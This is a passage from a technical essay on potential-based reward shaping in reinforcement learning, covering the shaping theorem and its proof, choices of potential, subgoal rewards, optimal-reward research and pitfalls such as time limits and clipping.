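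The formula includes gamma because the agent receives the reward for stepping forward before the penalty for stepping back. Suppose the designer left gamma out, giving a reward of 3 for stepping from the first state to the second and a penalty of 3 for stepping back. If the agent discounts future rewards by a gamma of 0.99, a penalty of 3 one step later counts for only 2.97, so each lap would gain it 0.03 in extra reward. In the chain, 0.03 is too little to outweigh the penalty for the steps, but an agent that could move without penalty would have a reason to loop. The formula removes this gain by giving 2.97 for the forward step. Parr (2024) mentions in *Shaping* that people sometimes leave the discount out in practice.

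Parr's lecture introduces the idea through loops. Without discounting, the way to stop an agent from circling for its bonuses is to make the extra rewards on every loop sum to zero, which differences of potentials do. A negative sum would also stop the circling, but it can do damage when the agent is supposed to go round a loop, as the delivery robot is. If the extra rewards took away more on each round than the delivery was worth, the robot would do better to stay at the depot.

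### Why the best action stays the same

The cancelling sum compares whole policies. Klassen also goes through a proof that works one decision at a time, using the Bellman relation.

Let Q(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The original rewards satisfy

Q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

where R(s, a, s′) is the reward for the move and E averages over the possible next states. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. On the right, also add γΦ(s′) and subtract it again, which changes nothing:

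Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ ( Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

The second Φ(s′) can go inside the maximum because it is the same number for every action a′. Now write Q̂(s, a) for Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The middle terms on the right are the extra reward F, so the equation becomes

Q̂(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + F(s, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q̂(s′, a′) ]

This is the Bellman equation for the new rewards. With gamma below 1 and bounded rewards, it has only one solution, so Q̂ gives the optimal returns when the agent receives the extra rewards.

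Shaping therefore lowers the return of every action in a given state by the same amount, Φ(s). In the fourth state of the chain, going forward is worth 100 under the original rewards, and stepping back before heading for the goal is worth 96.02. With shaping, they are worth 91 and 87.02, so going forward is still better by 3.98.

The same subtraction applies to the value of any policy. So a policy whose return is within 1 of the best possible with shaping is also within 1 of the best possible without shaping. This is useful because learners often find a good policy without finding the best one.

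The proof doesn't require the potentials to be accurate. If the designer wrongly gives the key a potential of 15, the agent gets 15 for picking it up and 10 − 15 = −5 at the locked door, so the total is still 10. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this because it takes potentials from a model that processes images and text and may misjudge how close a state is to the goal.

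### What the converse rules out

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. For any extra reward that isn't a difference of potentials, there is some environment and some original reward for which the policy that earns the most from the two rewards combined earns less of the original reward than the agent could have earned.

The cancelling sum shows roughly why. Jenner and colleagues prove that if an extra reward has the same discounted sum along every endless path from a given state, it must be a difference of bounded potentials. Any other bounded extra reward therefore favours some path over another with the same starting point. Suppose the agent can choose between two such paths, and the extra reward adds 3 along the first and 1 along the second. If the original reward is higher by 1 on the second path, the agent should take that path, but the extra reward puts the first path ahead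 by 1.

Under the converse, other kinds of bonus can still be harmless in some tasks. In the chain, for example, the direct route was still the best at a gamma of 0.99, even with the bonuses of 3. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a particular task, and these include more than differences of potentials. But a designer has to know something about the task to use one of the others safely.

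The 1999 proof allows for an environment in which an action could lead from any state to any other. Designers usually know more than this. Someone training a robot on a grid knows that it can't jump between opposite corners, even if they don't know where the walls are. Jenner and colleagues show that such partial knowledge often doesn't help. Differences of potentials remain the only safe extra rewards so long as, whenever two next states are possible, different actions could lead to them. Knowing that the environment is a grid therefore isn't enough to make any other bonus safe.

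### Paying for a level and paying for a change

The shaping formula rewards an agent for changes in the potential. A designer who wants the agent to reach promising states could instead reward it for being in them, but that would reward the level of the potential.

Suppose again that gamma is 0.99 in the chain, but that the agent now receives the full potential of each state it enters, in addition to the original reward. Going to the goal is worth about 112. Walking to the fourth state and then stepping back and forth between the fourth and the third is worth about 645, because the agent collects 9 and 6 in turn, less 1 for each step. The agent therefore does much better by looping, at a gamma where even the flat bonuses of 3 did no harm. Rewarding changes in the same potentials instead makes the goal worth 94.1 and the loop worth −100.

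The three-state circuit is an even clearer case, because its numbers were the states' true values, 18.6 for the means and 19.8 for the end. Mixing a tenth of these values into the reward kept the agent at the means for ever. Suppose the designer instead rewards changes in value, with no discounting. The agent gets 18.6 for reaching the means and 1.2 more for reaching the end, then loses 19.8 when it returns to the common state. These extra rewards sum to zero on each circuit, so going round still earns an average of 0.19 per step. Staying at the means earns no extra reward, so the agent loses 1 at every step, as it should.

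The values the designer used are harmless, and can even be helpful, when the agent has to give back the reward it received for reaching a valuable state. Using them was therefore not the problem with that mixture.

With discounting, the agent is also penalised for standing still. If it could wait in the fourth state of the chain, each step of waiting would bring an extra reward of 0.99 × 9 − 9 = −0.09. If it waited forever, the discounted penalties would add up to 0.09 / (1 − 0.99) = 9, which is the potential of that state. An agent that keeps its progress but never finishes therefore gradually loses all the extra reward it received for that progress.

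### Choosing the potential

Bahrpeyma divides the theory of shaping into two questions: when a solution to the shaped task also solves the original, and when the shaped task is easier to learn. The theorem settles the first question for any fixed potential. Researchers know much less about the second, because the answer depends on the potential.

In principle, the ideal potential for each state is its value. In the chain, with gamma at 0.99, the optimal values are about 94.06, 96.02, 98 and 100. With these as the potentials, every forward step earns exactly 0, including the step to the goal, and going back from the second state to the first loses about 3.9. An agent could then act correctly by comparing only the immediate rewards. Klassen points out that this choice makes the value of every state 0, which makes learning easy. According to Parr, an algorithm that computes values by repeatedly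 going through all the states would then finish after one pass.

A designer who already knew these values would not need to train an agent. In practice the designer would have to estimate them, and Ng, Harada and Russell tested on a grid how much a rough estimate helps.

In the set-up Klassen describes, the agent starts in one corner of a square grid and has to reach the opposite corner. It can try to move in any of the four directions. The attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise the agent moves in a random direction. Each step gives a reward of −1, with no discounting, so the best policy is the one that finishes soonest on average.

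Away from the edges, half the random moves bring the agent closer to the goal and half take it further away. Trying to move towards the goal therefore gains about 0.8 squares per step on average. If the agent is d squares from the goal, counting horizontal and vertical moves, it needs about d/0.8 steps. This gives the potential

Φ₀ = −d / 0.8

For example, the potential is −12.5 at ten squares from the goal. The experiments compared learning with this potential, with half this potential, and with no shaping.

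We can work out what the potential does for a learner that knows nothing yet. Without shaping, every step earns −1, so a single step gives no hint about which direction is better. With Φ₀, a step that brings the agent one square closer earns −1 + 1.25 = 0.25, and a step that takes it one square further away earns −1 − 1.25 = −2.25. Trying to move towards the goal actually brings the agent closer nine times in ten, so it earns

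0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × (−2.25) = 0

on average. Trying to move away earns −2 on average. The agent can learn the difference within a few steps, long before it first reaches the goal. With half the potential, the averages are −0.5 and −1.5, which still favours the right direction but less strongly.

Ng, Harada and Russell conclude that potentials based on distance or on subgoals can substantially reduce learning time. The grid is a favourable case, because distance is nearly all that matters there. In a maze, a potential based on simple distance rewards the agent for entering a dead end that points towards the goal and penalises it for coming out again. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) cites maze experiments by Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt in which a reward based on the length of the shortest path worked better than one based on simple distance. A bad potential can slow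 learning and send the agent exploring in the wrong places. Parr answers that the damage is limited, since the optimal policy remains the same.

Choosing a potential is closely related to choosing a learner's starting estimates. In *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Okudo and Yamada (2021) describe a result by Wiewiora about two learners. One receives potential-based rewards, while the other receives only the original rewards but starts with estimates that are higher by the potential of each state. If the two have the same experiences, they change their estimates by the same amounts, and if they choose actions by comparing estimates, they also choose each action with the same probability.

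For example, the designer who believed that the locked room held 15 started with an estimate of 15 for the key, and one visit moved it halfway towards 10, to 12.5. If he had instead given the key a potential of 15 and started the estimate at 0, the agent would have got −5 at the locked door. The estimate would then have moved halfway from 0 to −5, to −2.5, and adding the potential of 15 gives 12.5 again.

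For learners of this kind, then, rewarding progress leads to the same behaviour as rewarding only ends and putting the designer's knowledge into their starting estimates.

### Flags that stay collected

For the second experiment, Ng, Harada and Russell added four numbered flags to the grid. The agent had to pick them up in order before going to the goal, so each flag was a subgoal.

The potential depends on how many flags the agent has picked up, which its position on the grid doesn't show. An agent standing next to the second flag may have just collected it or may be about to. The state in the experiment therefore included the flags collected so far, so an agent with one flag was in a different state from an agent on the same square with two.

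The simpler of the two potentials in this experiment was

Φ₀ = −((5 − n − 0.5) / 5) × t

Here n is the number of flags collected and t is the estimated number of steps needed to reach the goal. The formula divides the task into five equal stages, one for each flag and one for the goal, and counts the agent as halfway through its current stage. If t is 50, an agent with no flags has a potential of −45, which rises to −35, −25, −15 and −5 as it collects the four flags. The agent therefore gets 10 for each flag, and another 5 when it reaches the goal and its potential becomes 0.

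These rewards add up to 45 on every run that finishes. A run of 50 steps totals −50 + 45 = −5, while one of 60 steps totals −15. The faster run is ahead by 10, as it would be without shaping. But with shaping, the agent gets feedback at the first flag instead of having to complete all five stages before finding out that it did something right.

A second potential used a more finely tuned estimate of the remaining steps. The experiment compared both potentials with no shaping, and the paper's claim of faster learning is about these subgoal potentials.

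Because the agent can't lose a flag, the flag rewards in this task are equivalent to a one-off bonus of 10 each. Such a bonus is safe here because every run that finishes has to collect all four flags. But at the fork, where only one route has a key, a one-off bonus for the key led to the wrong choice. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies rewards that language models write for other agents, also warns about one-off bonuses for milestones, and more strongly about bonuses at every step, which can encourage the agent to put off finishing.

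Subgoals can also guide an agent without forcing it to pass through them. *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models* (2022) describes an agent that estimates the value of each subgoal by planning and uses those estimates to guide its main policy. The paper notes that a policy restricted to routes through the subgoals may miss a better route that avoids them all, so it uses the estimates as potentials, which draw the agent towards good subgoals without changing which route is best.

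### Subgoals from people

Okudo and Yamada tested whether ordinary people could supply useful subgoals. They set the potential to the number of subgoals the agent has reached so far, in order, multiplied by a constant η (eta). As in the flag experiment, the agent has to keep a record, because the potential depends on the history of states it has visited. They show that the extra rewards still cancel when the potential depends on histories instead of single states.

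They used three tasks. In the first, an agent had to navigate four rooms joined by hallways, and each move failed a third of the time. In the second, it had to steer a ball around obstacles to a target. Ten people without relevant expertise marked two subgoals for each of these two tasks. In the third, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a box and carry it to a target. Five other people described in words how they would teach this. All five gave the same two subgoals, which were reaching a position from which the arm could grasp the box and then grasping it.

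Okudo and Yamada compared learning with these subgoals, with random subgoals and with no shaping. They also tried a "naive" potential that was equal to η in the subgoal states and 0 everywhere else, so that the agent lost it as soon as it moved on. The table gives the average amount of training each method needed to reach a set standard (an epoch is a batch of training runs):

| Task and standard | No shaping | People's subgoals | Random subgoals | Naive potential |
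|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms: under 50 steps | 53.9 episodes | 35.9 | 37.7 | 376 |
| Ball: under 1,000 steps | 101 episodes | 63.7 | 72.4 | 92.0 |
| Robot arm: 60% success | 110 epochs | 75.1 | 175 | 189 |

People's subgoals did best in all three tasks, but the improvement over no shaping was statistically significant only in the ball task. In the four rooms, they saved 18 episodes, a third of the training. This difference may have failed to reach significance because the test compared all four methods together and the results with the naive potential varied so much (a standard deviation of 444 episodes). For the robot arm, people's subgoals were significantly better than random ones.

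The naive potential did badly even though it has the right form and leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In the four rooms, where η was 0.01 and γ was 0.99, an agent that reached a subgoal got 0.0099 and then lost 0.01 on its next move, whether it went on towards the goal or back the way it came. At the end of training, agents with this potential took an average of 552 steps to finish, compared with 19 for agents whose potential stayed high after a subgoal. For a subgoal to help with the rest of the task, the agent has to keep the credit for reaching it until it finishes the task or loses what it gained.

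Random subgoals did almost as well as subgoals chosen by people in the first two tasks. Okudo and Yamada attribute this to how often a random state lies on an optimal route. About 65 per cent of random states did in the four rooms task, and about 20 per cent in the ball task. In the robot arm task none did, and learning with random subgoals took far more training than learning without shaping. So what people know about a task matters most when good intermediate states are rare, which is also when an agent is least likely to find them by itself.

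The results were also sensitive to η. The best setting was 0.01 in the four rooms, where the goal gave a reward of 1, and 100 in the ball task, where it gave 10,000. Both are a hundredth of the reward for the goal. Setting η to 1 in the four rooms could make performance worse, possibly because the penalty for standing still also applies when the agent moves without reaching anything new. After two subgoals the potential would be 2, so each further step would subtract 0.02, and fifty steps would subtract as much as the goal gives. The best policy would not change, but an agent that hadn't yet found the goal would mostly learn that reaching subgoals increases the penalty for every later step.

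## The view that limited learners need subgoals rewarded as ends

Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best. That guarantee matters less for an agent that will never find the best policy, because its life is too short, it can't see enough, or it can't plan far enough ahead. The designer of such an agent mostly cares how good the policy it does find is. On this view, the designer should choose whatever reward function makes the agent do best in practice, even if it rewards subgoals as ends and never subtracts that reward later.

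### The best reward for a given agent

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separate the designer's measure of success from the reward the agent learns from. They call the measure fitness. It is a score for the agent's whole life, such as the number of meals it ate. The best reward r* for an agent is the one that gives the highest fitness on average:

r* = arg maxᵣ E[ F(h) ]

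Here h is the history of the agent's life when it learns from reward r, F(h) is the fitness of that life, and E averages over chance and over all the environments the agent might be placed in. Because h depends on the agent, two agents with the same designer and task can have different best rewards.

One of the candidate reward functions rewards only fitness, so the best candidate can't do worse than that. Only an experiment can show whether the best one does better and, if so, what it rewards.

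On this view, double counting seems less worrying. A reward for a subgoal still inflates the agent's total reward, but the designer judges the agent by its fitness, in which the end is counted only once. The inflation matters only if it leads the agent to eat less.

### Paying an agent not to be thirsty

Singh, Lewis and Barto tested the idea on an agent that needs food and water. It lives for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four connected rooms. Food is always available in one corner and water in another, and the corners differ from one life to the next. After eating, the agent isn't hungry for one step, and that step adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and after a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step.

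They tried 3,240 rewards, each of which assigned a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. This one did best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most for thirst. In that row, the reward is 0.04 lower for each step the agent is thirsty. Every reward that beat the best purely fitness-based one also penalised thirst, although the designer's measure does not include thirst.

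The penalty probably helps because the agent starts out not knowing what drinking leads to. It has to drink and then cross the grid to the food before thirst returns. If only eating is rewarded, the agent sees no value in drinking until it has learned this connection. With the penalty, drinking improves its reward immediately. Drinking is useful in every environment, so the reward can reflect that from the start, but the agent still has to learn where the water is in its own environment.

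Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range around that value beat having no penalty. Under some other rewards, the agent was free of thirst far more of the time but ate too rarely. Under the best reward, even the less rewarded kind of meal gives 0.51 more than being hungry and not thirsty, about thirteen times the penalty, so the agent has little reason to stay beside the water.

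### Limits a reward can make up for

The best reward function sometimes gives more reward for the means than for the end. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) describes a simulated bird that looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. When the bird eats a worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird can see a worm only when they are on the same square. It builds a model of its world and uses it to plan, but the model leaves out which corridors the bird has already checked.

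The candidate rewards combined a payment for eating with a payment for novelty. The novelty payment was proportional to 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. Over lives of 10,000 steps, averaged across 200 runs, the results were:

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
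| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for eating typically got stuck after about one worm, because its model kept predicting food where it had found food before. Moving at random worked far better than pursuing the designer's goal with a bad model.

The best reward weights novelty nearly seven times as heavily as eating. The bird therefore goes in circles, but long circuits earn more than short ones. Before weighting, shuttling between two squares repeats each action every two steps and earns 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 per step. A tour of all three corridors takes 16 moves and earns 1 − 1/16, or about 0.94 per step, and it takes the bird past every place where a worm could be.

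Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied how limited the bird was. In one version, it could see the worm from anywhere but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead, from 0 to 9. With no planning, it moved at random whatever the reward. With a depth of 8 or more, it could always plan its way to the worm, and no reward did better than one for worms alone. The novelty reward helped at depths in between, and at some of them it helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

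The gain comes from a mismatch between the task and the agent, and improving the agent can remove it. When Sorg and colleagues gave the bird that couldn't see distant worms a memory of the corridors it had checked, it ate 0.115 worms per step. Without that memory, it ate 0.075 per step with the best reward.

Singh and colleagues argue that potential-based shaping can't make up for such limits. The best plan the forgetful bird's model can find leaves it stuck, and shaping wouldn't change which plan is best. They also point out that the effect of shaping wears off as the agent learns. In another of their experiments, food appeared, in closed boxes, only during the second half of the agent's 20,000-step life. The best reward function gave a hungry agent 0.04 more when a box was just opening than at other times, so the agent kept opening boxes through 10,000 steps without food and was ready when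 the food came. If that bonus had faded too early, the agent would have lost the habit.

### Why animals want food and not descendants

Singh and colleagues compare this with evolution. Natural selection takes the place of the designer, reproductive success is the measure, and an animal's built-in likes and dislikes are its reward. Animals want food, water and sex. They don't choose each meal by estimating its effect on their number of descendants, and they would estimate it badly if they tried.

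Singh and colleagues quote a related argument about human preferences, in which the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels say that an agent that fully understood the causes and statistics of its world would leave more descendants if it cared only about descendants. Without that understanding, "there is evolutionary value in placing utility on intermediate actions". Yudkowsky's creature that cares only about its genes would understand why it needs to eat, but a newborn animal wouldn't.

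Evolution seems to have made some means rewarding in themselves, so that animals don't have to learn their value by finding out what they lead to. Singh and colleagues review evidence that the liking for exploration isn't learned this way. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to connect it with food or comfort. Hungry rats will sometimes explore a new space instead of eating. And a learned liking fades if the thing it predicts stops turning up, whereas the liking for exploration doesn't.

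*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) brings the comparison closer to nature. Its simulated agents inherit a reward function from a parent and learn from it while they live. Births and deaths depend on each agent's age and energy, and no central procedure selects which agents reproduce.

The comparison explains why subgoal rewards can be useful, but it gives designers little justification for inventing their own. Evolved rewards were tested over an enormous number of lives. Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 rewards for the boxes alone, and they still endorse the advice not to put hunches about how to do a task into the reward. Evolved rewards also go wrong. Animals eagerly eat food that does nothing for their bodily needs, and well-fed animals will work hard for electrical stimulation of the brain.

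### Subgoals an agent can reach only once

Thirst returns and the agent can find novelty again, so both rewards needed careful tuning to keep it from collecting them at the expense of food. The agent can't loop to collect the same reward repeatedly if it can reach the subgoal only once per episode. *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* calculates how much computation such subgoals save in deterministic tasks.

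It measures computation in sweeps. A sweep applies the Bellman relation to every state at once, starting from values of 0. After one sweep, only states one step from a reward have a positive value, and each further sweep extends this by one step. If only the end earns a reward and it is 8 steps from the start, the agent needs 8 sweeps before its values can guide it there.

In the single-path setting, every route to the end passes the same subgoals in the same order. If each subgoal also earns a reward, the agent only needs to see as far as the next reward. The number of sweeps needed falls from the whole distance to the end to the longest gap between neighbouring rewards. In the paper's example, with two subgoals on the way, it falls from 8 to 3. On a route of 100 steps with a subgoal every 10, it would fall from 100 to 10. The agent still finds the shortest path, since every route that reaches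 the end collects the same subgoal rewards and a shorter route collects them sooner.

A test with the video game Pac-Man shows both the saving and what happens when a subgoal is repeatable. The player wins by eating every food pellet without being caught by a ghost. Winning earned 10 and losing cost 10. The table gives the share of games the agent won after different amounts of training:

| Extra reward | 500 games | 1,000 games | 2,500 games |
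|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.6% | 96.0% |
| 1 for each pellet | 33.0% | 78.0% | 98.4% |
| 1 for each pellet and 1 for each step survived | 1.9% | 2.5% | 12.9% |

Pellets are safe to reward because the agent can eat each one only once and has to eat them all to win. Survival is just as necessary for winning, but the agent can collect a reward for it by dodging the ghost without eating any pellets. The pellet reward made a very large difference after 1,000 games and very little after 2,500, which is consistent with it mainly helping learners that have had little training.

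In the multi-path setting, which is more common in practice, different routes pass different subgoals. The agent still needs fewer sweeps, because under certain conditions on the rewards and distances it can head for the nearest subgoal, then the next, until the end is within reach, but it may no longer take the shortest path.

The paper tests this on a grid with three routes to the end, all blocked by locked doors. Picking up a key or opening a door earned 2, once each, and the discount factor was 0.9. When the end was worth 10, the trained agent took a route of 24 steps and collected 12 from subgoals. When the end was worth 1,000, it took the shortest route, about 12 steps, and collected about 4 from subgoals.

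Raising the end's reward worked only because of discounting. At a gamma of 0.9, an end worth 1,000 is worth 314 to an agent that will reach it on its 12th step and 89 to one that will reach it on its 24th. That difference outweighs the 8 points from subgoals. Without discounting, the end would add the same amount to either route, and the longer one would stay ahead by 8 however large the end's reward was.

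### Three subgoals and a better end

Subgoals rewarded only once can also lead an agent to the wrong end. Suppose one route has three subgoals, each with a one-time reward of 2, and an end worth 10. Another route has no subgoals and an end worth 14. Without discounting, the first route scores 2 + 2 + 2 + 10 = 16, so the agent takes it. The agent can't repeat subgoals for more reward, but it still reaches an end worth 4 less than the other. Any reward above 4/3 per subgoal would have the same effect.

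Whether the designer should mind depends on how well the agent would have done without help. For illustration, let it succeed as often as agents did in the paper's test with three routes and fewer doors, with and without subgoal rewards. Assume that an agent that succeeds without them finds the 14, and that one that fails gets nothing. By the designer's measure, the averages are:

| Training episodes | Only ends rewarded | Subgoals rewarded too |
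|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3% of 14 = 0.4 | 90% of 10 = 9 |
| 80 | 10% of 14 = 1.4 | 100% of 10 = 10 |
| 120 | 43% of 14 = 6.0 | 100% of 10 = 10 |
| 160 | 74% of 14 = 10.4 | 100% of 10 = 10 |

If a learner has to stop after 40 episodes, the distorted reward is much better. By 160 episodes it is slightly worse, and with enough training the gap would grow to 4.

### When the learner or the world changes

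The main weakness of the view is that designers usually go on to improve a weak learner, and a reward fitted to the weak version may then hold it back. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested how far a reward depends on its learner, using a version of the food-and-water task with 5,196 possible rewards. They changed the discount factor, the learning rate or the learning algorithm and ranked the rewards again by how well the agents fed themselves. The rankings were largely uncorrelated, and some rewards that worked well for one learner worked badly for another.

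They also asked 30 experts to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward for the task. Sixty-eight per cent fitted their reward too closely to their own choice of algorithm or settings, and 53 per cent wrote a reward whose best policy wasn't the intended behaviour. Booth and colleagues trace part of the trouble to the experts' tendency to rate how good each situation and action was, even though the algorithm adds the ratings up. That is much the same mistake as giving the key at the fork a reward of 10 because holding it is worth 10.

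A reward fitted to one environment can still work well in another. Sorg and colleagues looked for the best reward in a grid with a dark room, where the agent couldn't tell two squares apart. The reward they found penalised the agent for going where its predictions kept failing. With the same reward in a grid where a fan blew it off course, the agent ate 0.078 worms per step, nearly as many as with the best reward for that grid (0.081) and more than twice as many as when it was rewarded only for eating worms (0.034). But both grids had one spot the agent couldn't model, and the agent was the same in both.

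Rewarding subgoals as ends is therefore justified under fairly narrow conditions. The learner must have a limitation that the designer can't easily fix. The subgoal must help in every environment the agent will meet, as water does. The agent must not be able to gain extra reward by repeating the subgoal, unless repetition is useful. The designer must also set the size of the subgoal's reward by testing how well agents achieve the real objective, and test again whenever the learner changes. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* adds that searching for a better reward may be particularly useful when environments vary, when they change over time, or when the agent's life is short.

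Marklund and colleagues accept that rewarding means can produce useful behaviour sooner. Their three-state circuit does not meet these conditions, because its agent can stay at the means forever. Most experiments supporting the view use small grids, where a designer can try thousands of rewards, which nobody could do with a learner that takes months to train.

The reward can also change as the learner improves. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) analyses a scheme in which the learner starts by picking actions at random and the reward penalises only the worst one. Once the learner has dropped that action, the reward also penalises the second worst, and so on. With four actions, three rounds would leave only the best. No single reward has to suit both the beginner and the expert, but whoever sets the rewards must already know which actions are bad.

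## What the guarantee of potential-based shaping leaves open

The proof that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged assumes that a run either goes on forever or ends in a state with potential 0, and that each state's potential is a fixed number. If either assumption fails, shaping can change which policy is best. Other problems arise even when every assumption holds, because the theorem compares finished policies and doesn't address how long an agent takes to find a good one.

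### What is left over when an episode ends

After n steps, the extra rewards add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). In an endless run with discounting, the first term shrinks to 0. But most training runs in episodes, which often end at a time limit. Marek Grześ showed in 2017 that the first term then stays in the total, as Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) explain in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*. Because the agent's choices affect which state it ends in, this term can favour one policy over another.

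In the chain of four states, the potentials were 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal had a potential of 0. To keep the numbers simple, suppose there is no discounting, steps cost nothing, the goal gives 5, and the agent can wait where it is until the episode stops after ten steps:

| Behaviour | Original reward | Extra rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the goal | 5 | 3 + 3 + 3 − 9 = 0 | 5 |
| Wait in the fourth state until time runs out | 0 | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 | 9 |
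| The same, with the potential set to 0 at the time limit | 0 | 3 + 3 + 3 − 9 = 0 | 0 |

The agent does best by waiting one step from the goal, because it never has to give back the 9 it received for getting there. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to 0 at the last step of every episode, wherever the agent is. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that this includes episodes a trainer cuts off. Bahrpeyma adds that if the agent learns its potential from experience, the designer has to impose the zero, because learning won't necessarily produce it.

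The remedy restores the guarantee but can mislead an agent early in training. In an example from *Reward Machines* (2020), an agent has to deliver coffee without breaking any decorations. The potential is negative throughout the episode and 0 at the end, so any ending earns a positive extra reward, including breaking a decoration, which earns 0.9 or 1. Delivering the coffee is still the best policy, but an agent that has never done so has learned only that breaking a decoration earns more reward than continuing, which earns at most 0.1 per step.

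*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately leaves the final potentials above 0. If they are all 0, an episode's return doesn't show how close the agent came to the goal. The paper accepts that this choice may change the best policy because it speeds up learning. In the table, the leftover 9 shows that the agent got close, but it also makes waiting the best choice.

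### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Wiewiora's result, that shaping is equivalent to raising a learner's starting estimates, comes from a short proof in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003). Let Q(s, a) be the shaped learner's current estimate for action a in state s. After each step, it corrects this estimate in proportion to

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

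A second learner gets no extra rewards, but its estimates are higher by Φ in every state. It corrects them in proportion to

r + γ maxₐ′ ( Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) ) − ( Q(s, a) + Φ(s) )

These two expressions are equal, so the estimates remain Φ apart. Most learners compare estimates only within a state, so the difference doesn't affect what they do. A learner that tried any action with an estimate above 50 would behave differently.

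For most learners, then, the guarantee is less impressive than it sounds. A learner that eventually finds the best policy from any starting estimates will also find it with any potential, and for the same reason. But how long this takes can depend heavily on the starting estimates. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that the time an agent needs to reach the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the estimates are too low, but grows only polynomially if they are too high and the environment is deterministic. So a poor potential can make learning impractically slow even when all the theorem's assumptions hold.

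*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) objects that the equivalence holds only under the unrealistically strict condition that both learners have the same experiences. I think this is too harsh for simple learners, because two learners that choose each action with the same probability at every step will have the same experiences on average. The objection is stronger for learners that build a model of their environment, since the paper cites a proof that some forms of shaping speed them up. Potentials that change over time also have no equivalent set of starting estimates, even though they can leave the best policy unchanged.

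### Choosing the size and level of a potential

Even the ideal potential, the true value of each state, can fail if the agent's starting estimates are wrong for it. Müller and Kudenko tested this potential on a 25-by-25 grid that the agent had to cross from corner to corner. The agent learned quickly when its estimates started at 0, but when they started at 1 or −1, it still hadn't learned the route after 100,000 steps.

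When an agent first visits a region, every estimate there still has its starting value. An action's estimate goes up only if its reward, including the extra reward, is higher than (1 − γ) times that value. If γ is 0.95, the goal gives 1 and the estimates start at −1, this threshold is −0.05. Forty squares from the goal, a step towards it earns 0 and a step away loses about 0.013, so either step raises its own estimate. An agent that happens to try the wrong step first will then prefer it to the actions still at −1. If the estimates start at 1 instead, the threshold is 0.05 and even the right step lowers its estimate, so in every state the agent turns to the actions it hasn't tried.

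Müller and Kudenko solve this by adding the same number to every potential except the final one. Adding 1 in this example lowers each extra reward by 0.05. The right step now exactly meets the threshold and the wrong step falls below it. Adding 1 is the same as raising the starting estimates from −1 to 0, by Wiewiora's result. They tested the solution on the grid with a potential based on distance. For each starting value they tried, only the matching shift led to the best policy within 250,000 steps.

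The shift worked less reliably when every step had a reward of −1. When estimates start at 0, the matching shift is −20, which adds 20 to the reward for ending an episode anywhere, including by running out of time. In some runs the agent learned very quickly, but in others it kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had been cut off. This happened because the setup violated the proof's assumption that the state includes everything relevant to what happens next. The agent knew which square it was on but not how much time was left.

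Discounting penalises the agent for standing still and, when the potential changes smoothly, can also penalise small steps forward. At a potential of 9 and a gamma of 0.99, the agent has to raise the potential by more than about 0.09 in one step to earn a positive shaping reward. Müller and Kudenko recommend potentials that grow exponentially. With a suitable shift, the smallest improvement that earns a positive reward is then the same everywhere.

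The size of the extra rewards can also cause problems when the learner uses a neural network. *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models* reports that one such learner settled on a poor policy in a game about steering a ball past obstacles, where the extra rewards were occasionally more than ten times as large as the game's own. The learner did well after the researchers either multiplied the extra rewards by 0.1 or clipped them to between −1 and 1.

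Multiplying the shaping reward by 0.1 keeps the guarantee, because a tenth of a potential is still a potential, but clipping the reward doesn't. Suppose an agent goes from a potential of 0 to 3 in three steps of 1, then drops back to 0 in one step. Without discounting, it gains 3 and should then lose 3. Clipping at -1 reduces the loss to 1, so each lap earns 2 and the agent again has a reason to go in circles.

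### Methods that learn from the whole return

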